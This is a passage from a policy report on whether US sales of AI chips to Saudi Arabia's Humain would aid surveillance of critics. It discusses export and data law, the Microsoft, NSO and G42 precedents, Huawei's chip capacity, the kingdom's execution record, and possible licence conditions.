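American law applies to American operators in Saudi Arabia, but it deals mainly with data and exports. US investigators would normally use the CLOUD Act to get data from AWS in Riyadh for a criminal case, not to monitor how a ministry uses AI.

Another US law, the Stored Communications Act, generally bars American providers from giving the contents of people's messages directly to a foreign government. The law makes an exception for governments that have an agreement with Washington, but they must protect privacy and civil liberties to qualify. Saudi Arabia does not seem to have such an agreement. It is less clear how far the ban protects data that a foreign subsidiary stores abroad. An employee in Riyadh who refused a Saudi order could also face arrest.

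Export law can also bind people who work on the chips after the sale. In its analysis of the Emirati rule, Morgan Lewis points to a general ban on dealing with controlled goods while knowing of a violation, and knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability". An engineer who serviced Humain's chips after learning that the company had broken its licence could therefore be breaking the law. But using the chips against critics would count as a violation only if the licence or another export rule forbade it.

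Saudi Arabia has proposed giving foreign law a formal place in its data centres. On 14 April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. It would create "data embassies", where foreign law governs the data. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's sole use, under that country's law.
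- An extended hub would let an operator host its own data or its customers' data. The law of a foreign country would govern its services. Both this type and the private hub would need an agreement between that country and Saudi Arabia.
- A virtual hub would let a provider based in Saudi Arabia host data for foreign customers under the law of their home country. Saudi Arabia would have to approve the country, but the two governments would not need an agreement.

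The consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft has apparently not become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated law firm guide, describes it as neither enacted nor in force.

If it passed, AWS might be able to run its Riyadh zone as an extended hub under US law, provided the two governments signed an agreement. That would meet part of the rights groups' objection about access to data, though Saudi agencies could still process the data they already have on Humain's ordinary clusters. The protection would also depend on the Saudi government honouring the agreement, since its police would still control the site.

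### When Microsoft and NSO cut off a government

Microsoft has shown that an American cloud company can cut off a government's security service. In 2022 Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, began storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call exposed the storage system on 6 August 2025.

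After the report, Microsoft opened a new review with outside lawyers. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not looked at the customer's content. Microsoft's business records, including records of the unit's storage in the Netherlands, supported parts of the report. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

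The system ran for about three years before journalists exposed it, and Microsoft then took seven weeks to cut the unit off. By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's part in the system ended, but the surveillance probably continued.

The same thing would be less likely to happen in Saudi Arabia. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. A Saudi official who leaked such information could face a terrorism charge. If Humain ran the system, there might also be no American employee who knew about it.

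NSO's dealings with Saudi Arabia are a closer parallel, because the customer was the Saudi state and the supplier needed its own government's permission to sell. The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO cancelled its Saudi contract after Jamal Khashoggi's murder in 2018, but resumed work for the kingdom in 2019 with the Israeli government's encouragement. The day before the murder, Citizen Lab had published its findings about the spyware on Omar Abdulaziz's phone. NSO therefore cancelled the contract only after outside researchers had exposed Saudi targeting and Khashoggi's death had caused an international scandal.

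The pause did not change how the spyware's users behaved. In the summer of 2020, a Pegasus customer hacked 18 phones belonging to Al Jazeera staff. Citizen Lab concluded, with medium confidence, that the customer was the Saudi government.

The New York Times also reported that Israel's defence ministry later declined to renew the Saudi licence because of abuse. NSO could no longer do routine maintenance, and the Saudi system began to fail. The crown prince phoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whose office ordered the ministry to solve the problem. Pegasus was working again that night. Israel was seeking closer ties with Gulf states at the time and wanted Saudi Arabia's help.

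The licence gave Israel power over the Pegasus spyware, but a phone call between two leaders was enough to set it aside. The United States would have less technical power over Humain, because Pegasus needs constant repair as phone makers close security holes, while a data centre can run for years on the chips it has. American leaders could also set their controls aside for political reasons. President Trump has already dismissed questions about the crown prince's role in Khashoggi's murder.

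### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft's agreement with G42, the Emirati AI company, contains the most detailed safeguards known from a Gulf AI deal. American officials were worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between companies, though both governments helped to shape it. The text is secret, but Chavez describes its main features.

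G42 agreed to follow US export law, tighten its security and screen its customers to exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would physically separate advanced chips and model weights from the rest of the data centre. In September 2024, five months after the investment, the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates.

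The agreement has a clear scope and a means of enforcement, and no one has published comparable details about Humain. But none of the safeguards that Chavez lists concerns the Emirati state's surveillance of its own critics. They also appear to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, and not G42's other projects or Stargate UAE, the far larger data centre campus that G42 is building.

No public report describes a breach or a penalty, so outsiders don't know how enforcement would work in practice. The evidence from G42's separation from China is mixed. The company removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The sale satisfied American concerns about the company, but according to Lawfare, control of those investments passed to a new fund under the Emirates' national security adviser, who also controls G42.

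G42 later sought its own chips by offering what it called "gold-standard" security. It promised "verifiable assurance against diversion", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Washington at first approved chips only for American companies in the Emirates, and did not approve any for G42 until November 2025. This suggests that American officials distinguish between American and local operators, and that the prospect of chips can persuade a Gulf company to accept close supervision. Washington used that influence to keep technology from China. It could presumably have asked for limits on domestic surveillance too, but there is no sign that it did.

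### Saudi orders to Meta and X

The Microsoft and NSO cases depended on whether a supplier would act against a government, whereas Meta and X, which had full control of their own systems, had to decide whether to refuse a government's order. On 30 April 2026, Meta began blocking critics' Facebook accounts inside Saudi Arabia at the government's request. This came to light quickly because Meta publishes reports on the content it restricts and the account holders could see what had happened. Twelve rights groups protested on 20 May, and CIVICUS Monitor reports that X had received similar requests and had not complied by then.

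The protest did not reverse the policy. Meta kept restricting accounts, and X began to comply on 13 July, at least 54 days after receiving the requests. Neither company is known to have complied because of servers in Saudi Arabia. The government could instead threaten their access to a large market, as it could with AWS or xAI.

The companies' critics learned of the orders within weeks because their own accounts were blocked. But with a data centre, Saudi citizens would receive no notice if a ministry fed their posts into a language model.

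## Whether refusal or engagement changes Saudi conduct

Refusing to sell the chips might help people who criticize the Saudi government by keeping computing power from the security services, or by giving the government a reason to treat its critics better. Chinese suppliers could sell Saudi Arabia enough chips to read its citizens' messages, but nowhere near enough for what Humain plans to build. A refusal would therefore do little to protect critics from surveillance, but Washington has more bargaining power than supporters of the deals usually admit. It is much harder to tell whether using that power would change how the kingdom treats its critics.

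### What Chinese companies could supply

Saudi ministries can already buy cloud services from Chinese companies. Huawei and Alibaba have had cloud regions in the kingdom for several years, and the Saudi communications ministry lists Alibaba Cloud alongside Oracle and Google. Arab News' *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services* reported that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, chose Riyadh for its first Middle Eastern cloud region as part of a $150 million investment. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Tencent had a licence to serve Saudi clients in government and finance, and ByteDance's cloud arm was building in Riyadh with the phone company Mobily. Tencent was expanding again in November, according to Jambi's *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (2026).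 These reports do not give the number of AI chips involved, so they are poor evidence that China could replace Nvidia.

Huawei, the obvious alternative to Nvidia, makes slower chips and fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that its main 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Multiplying speed by volume, they find that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power, and they expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, even if it makes 2 million chips.

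An Ascend 950 has one-seventh of the speed of the chips in Humain's licence, so it would take about 245,000 of them to match the 35,000 licensed chips, or 16% of Huawei's output for 2026. Matching the 600,000 Nvidia chips in Humain's larger plan, some of which are for American sites, would take 4.2 million Ascend 950s, or nearly three years of production at the 2026 rate.

Huawei also has plenty of customers at home. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, and that Huawei recently raised the price of those chips by 60%. Tencent itself has leased about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). Since Tencent rents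 American chips for its own models, it is unlikely to bring a huge cluster of Chinese chips to Riyadh.

But surveillance needs far fewer chips. By the earlier estimate, a single Huawei machine with 384 chips could read every text message in the kingdom. Beijing could easily spare one, and it has a political reason to. Huawei is leading a state-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad and is looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

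American law might deter some Saudi buyers from using Huawei chips. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, reports that BIS treats the use of Huawei's Ascend chips as a violation of American export controls. Humain could not risk a violation because it depends on American suppliers, but an intelligence agency with no business in the United States would have less to fear.

China's own export rules might also restrict Saudi access to Chinese AI. In October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad, so a Chinese company might need permission to put its best closed model in a Saudi data centre. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases, which includes the models a Saudi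 police force could most easily run today. Beijing could also grant licences for the restricted technology. The rules would give Beijing some control over what Saudi Arabia gets, but they are unlikely to keep out a small surveillance system.

### What the Huawei pledge shows

Humain has accepted at least two conditions aimed at China. It promised not to buy Huawei equipment and, as part of the deal for its export licences, agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its machines, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The training ban matters more for human rights because it restricts what customers may do with chips already in the kingdom, and Washington could forbid other uses in the same way.

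Neither promise has required Saudi Arabia to give up much. Humain still offers Chinese open models and has commissioned an Arabic one from MiniMax. Other Saudi buyers deal with Huawei directly. China Daily reported that in February 2025, before Amin made his promise public, the company that runs Riyadh's King Abdullah Financial District signed a memorandum with Huawei on AI and smart-city systems. The district belongs to PIF, Humain's majority owner. CW Pakistan describes further Saudi partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance on city management and "smart governance". These city systems could be more useful to the police than anything Humain gave up.

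There is no public sign that Washington has asked for a similar promise about prisoners or surveillance. One possible reason is that Riyadh would find it harder to give. Dropping a supplier whose chips were slow and scarce was a small sacrifice, whereas tolerating critics would limit the crown prince's power. Humain also could not free anyone, so the promise would have to come from the Saudi government. But the two governments signed their own AI agreement in November 2025 and could have included one in it.

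Compliance with some human rights conditions would be easy to check. Inspectors could easily find out whether a named prisoner had gone home or whether a former prisoner could board a plane. A ban on training Chinese models would be harder to verify, and inspectors would struggle to find out what an intelligence agency does with a few hundred chips.

The most likely explanation is that Washington did not want to ask for human rights concessions. Both parties in Congress care about keeping chips from China, and President Trump told an audience in Riyadh that he would not lecture the region on how to live. So nobody knows whether Saudi Arabia would, for example, lift travel bans on released activists to get Nvidia's chips. It would have a strong reason to consider such an offer, since China cannot supply the chips that Humain's plans require. But it might still refuse, because giving way once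 would invite more demands.

### Pressure after Khashoggi's death

After Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, the heads of JPMorgan, Uber and other companies withdrew from the kingdom's main investment conference. The following month the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 17 Saudis, though not on the crown prince. But many large financial firms sent executives to the conference again in 2019. In April of that year Saudi Arabia executed 37 people in one day. The pressure may have helped bring about the trial of Khashoggi's killers, but there was little sign of wider change in how the state treated critics.

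President Biden took a harder line at first. In February 2021 he ended American support for Saudi offensive operations in Yemen, including related arms sales. Within a week Saudi Arabia released Loujain al-Hathloul, though it did not let her leave the country. In January it had stopped executing people for drug offences. Courts also commuted the death sentences of three men arrested as teenagers, and all three were free by early 2022.

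This is probably the best evidence that pressure works, but the improvement did not last. In March 2022 Saudi Arabia executed 81 men in one day. Biden visited in July, when oil prices were high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Salma al-Shehab had been sentenced to six years in prison for her tweets, and weeks after the visit an appeals court raised the sentence to 34 years. Drug executions resumed in November. Opponents of engagement can argue that the kingdom became harsher once Washington needed it again, but the easing of pressure cannot explain all of the change, because the mass execution came four months before the visit.

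The Biden administration lifted its limits on selling offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia in August 2024, saying that the kingdom had kept its side of the bargain. The bargain was about Yemen, where Saudi air strikes had stopped with a truce in April 2022. It did not cover how Saudi courts treated people for their online posts, so the limits are weak evidence about whether a condition on the treatment of critics would work. If anything, they suggest that Riyadh pays attention to what a condition covers, although it had its own reasons to want to leave the war.

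### Engagement in Riyadh and Washington

In December 2024 the UN held its Internet Governance Forum, its main meeting on internet policy, in Riyadh. More than 70 groups had asked it to choose another host, according to ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024). That September, more than 40 groups had called on Saudi Arabia to free everyone it had jailed for online speech. Saudi Arabia had not done so two days before the forum opened, according to ALQST's *Civil society demands action ahead of Internet Governance Forum* (2024).

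Human Rights Watch and ALQST ran a workshop there on the UN's cybercrime treaty. Lina al-Hathloul, Loujain's sister and ALQST's head of advocacy, took part remotely because of fears for her safety. She described how Saudi Arabia uses its cybercrime and counter-terrorism laws against peaceful activists. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025), the forum's UN secretariat removed the recording on 19 December and published a version in January without large parts of her remarks. The secretariat also cut the names of detained activists from a moment of silence, but nothing about the Latin American countries the workshop discussed.

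The secretariat cited a rule against focusing on particular people or governments, and allowed no appeal. UN officials told the workshop's moderator, Joey Shea of Human Rights Watch, that the Saudi government had complained about her and asked them to withdraw her accreditation, but they let her keep it. The secretariat said it did not act on host governments' orders, and there is no proof that the Saudi complaint caused the cuts. Still, the evidence that the UN accommodated Saudi Arabia is clearer than any evidence that Saudi Arabia changed its conduct. A cloud company with billions of dollars invested in the country would probably find it harder to resist such a complaint than the UN did.

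Saudi authorities began releasing scores of prisoners of conscience within weeks of the forum. The forum may have helped by drawing attention to people imprisoned for online speech. FIFA had also just awarded Saudi Arabia the 2034 men's World Cup, which gave the government another reason to improve its image. Supporters and opponents of engagement can both cite the releases as evidence, since campaigners were publicly pressing the kingdom while foreign institutions were working with it.

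The crown prince's return to the White House on 18 November 2025 also had some visible effects. That week Saudi Arabia let Saad Almadi, a Saudi-American retiree it had jailed over tweets, fly home to Florida. ALQST found that it also carried out no executions between 10 November and 5 December. The pause may have been connected to the visit, or to the EU's human rights talks with Saudi officials in Brussels on 17 November. If so, the government timed executions to suit its diplomacy but did not change its policy, since executions resumed in December.

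### Executions, releases and women's rights

The yearly execution figures do not follow American policy closely. Those for 2018 to 2023 come from Amnesty International's annual reports on the death penalty, those for 2024 and 2025 from ALQST, and the 2026 figure from an AFP report in CR Hoy's *Arabia Saudita ejecuta a dos hombres por "terrorismo"* (2026). Counts vary a little, and ADHRB's *Executions in Saudi Arabia* (2026), for example, gives a range of 338 to 345 for 2024.

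| Year | Executions | American policy | Other Saudi decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 149 | Sanctions on 17 Saudis | Let women drive; arrested women who had campaigned for it |
| 2019 | 184 | Trump vetoed Congress's block on arms sales | Let adult women travel without a guardian's permission |
| 2020 | 27 | Little change | Promised to end executions for crimes committed as a minor |
| 2021 | 65 | Biden limited offensive weapons | Stopped drug executions; freed Loujain al-Hathloul |
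| 2022 | 196 | Biden visited in July | Gave al-Shehab 34 years; resumed drug executions |
| 2023 | 172 | Closer ties | Sentenced a retired teacher to death over online posts, later changed to 30 years |
| 2024 | 345 | Biden lifted the weapons limits | Hosted the UN internet forum |
| 2025 | 356 | Trump approved the chips and received the crown prince | Freed scores of prisoners; executed Turki al-Jasser |
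| 2026, to 14 November | 211 | Chip deliveries continued | Had American platforms block critics' accounts |

Drug executions rose from two in 2023 to 122 in 2024 and 240 in 2025, according to ALQST. Executions for all other offenses rose from about 170 to 223, then fell to 116. The record total in 2025 came from a campaign against drugs, not from more political cases. ALQST links that campaign to the government's fear of rising drug use, which has little to do with US policy.

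The number of executions is falling in 2026. At the pace up to mid-November, it would end the year at about 240, a third below 2025. Executions for terrorism, a charge the state sometimes uses against dissidents, are down from 40 in 2025 to 17 by AFP's count. Supporters of engagement could find this somewhat encouraging. But the pace has quickened since 24 June, when the year's total was 100, according to Teraz.sk's *AFP: V Saudskej Arábii tento rok popravili už 100 ľudí* (2026). The slower start may be partly due to Ramadan, when Saudi Arabia paused executions in 2025.

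In 2020, under international criticism, Saudi Arabia's official human rights commission said that nobody would be executed for a crime committed as a minor, but rights groups report that such executions have continued. ALQST points out that the government never published the decree behind the promise, and that in June 2021 it executed a man for protests he joined as a teenager. Since August 2025 it has executed five more people for protests they joined as minors, according to the rights group Reprieve. The latest was Jawad Qureiris, on 14 November 2026. He had taken part in protests at 14, and Reprieve says he confessed under torture. The interior ministry accused him and another man of shooting at security forces.

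Saudi women have gained more freedom than critics of the government have. They have been allowed to drive since 2018, and since 2019 they have been able to get a passport and travel abroad without a male guardian's consent. The share of Saudi women in work or looking for it has roughly doubled since 2016, to more than a third. Some of these changes came when relations with the West were poor. The rights group ALQST objects that a 2022 law on marriage and family wrote much of the guardianship system into statute.

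These reforms suited the crown prince's economic plans, but the government still did not tolerate dissent. Weeks before it granted women the right to drive, it arrested several women who had campaigned for that right, apparently to show that reform came from the crown prince and not from activists.

### Why these cases cannot prove cause

There are too few episodes, and too much else changed at the same time, to tell whether outside pressure changed Saudi conduct. The pandemic may have contributed to the low number of executions in 2020. The drug moratorium coincided with Biden's arrival, but Saudi officials may have decided on it for other reasons. Washington also eased the pressure when it wanted oil or investment, and Riyadh was freer to ignore criticism at those times. ALQST believes that reforms came during intense scrutiny and repression returned as the scrutiny faded. The dates partly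 fit this, but they would also fit a government that follows its own domestic plans and occasionally frees someone to please a visitor.

Dursun Peksen (2009), in *Better or Worse? The Effect of Economic Sanctions on Human Rights*, found that governments under economic sanctions between 1981 and 2000 tended to abuse their people more, especially when the sanctions were broad. This is a reason not to punish the whole Saudi economy, but it applies only loosely to refusing chips, which would leave Saudis no poorer than before, apart from the lost investment.

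Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) compared trade agreements and found that those with enforceable human rights standards were associated with less repression, while those with only soft language made little difference. Governments that sign strict agreements may already be more willing to reform, and Saudi Arabia is richer and harder to pressure than most of them. Even so, the finding counts against any approach, whether refusal or engagement, that makes no demands.

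### Between refusal and an open sale

One compromise is to sell the chips with published human rights conditions. The licence could bar the interior ministry and the intelligence services from using them, and require Humain to name its government customers. Humain has accepted a ban on training Chinese models, which suggests that such conditions are possible. Publishing them would let Saudi exiles and journalists compare them with what they hear from inside the kingdom. The best objection is that Washington probably wouldn't enforce the conditions. If an American president ignored a breach, Saudi critics would be no safer, and the published terms would still help Humain reassure investors.

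Washington could instead release the chips in stages and ask for a specific step before each one, such as lifting travel bans on former prisoners or letting UN experts visit political detainees. Humain already plans to grow in phases, and officials could check whether the Saudi government had taken each step. This would take advantage of China's inability to supply large clusters. But it would also turn prisoners into something the government could trade for chips. Saudi Arabia could free ten critics for one shipment and arrest ten others before the next, so the terms would have to cover new arrests as well as releases. The first shipment alone could also contain enough chips to run a system that reads everyone's messages.

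A third proposal would allow advanced chips only at sites that American companies own and run. A bill before Congress would partly do this by exempting trusted American operators from licensing, though it would still let Humain apply for its own chips. Under a strict version of the proposal, a company such as Amazon could refuse a police contract, close an account and keep records that an American court might later see. But Saudi agencies could avoid those sites by using the chips Humain already has or by buying a few hundred from Huawei.
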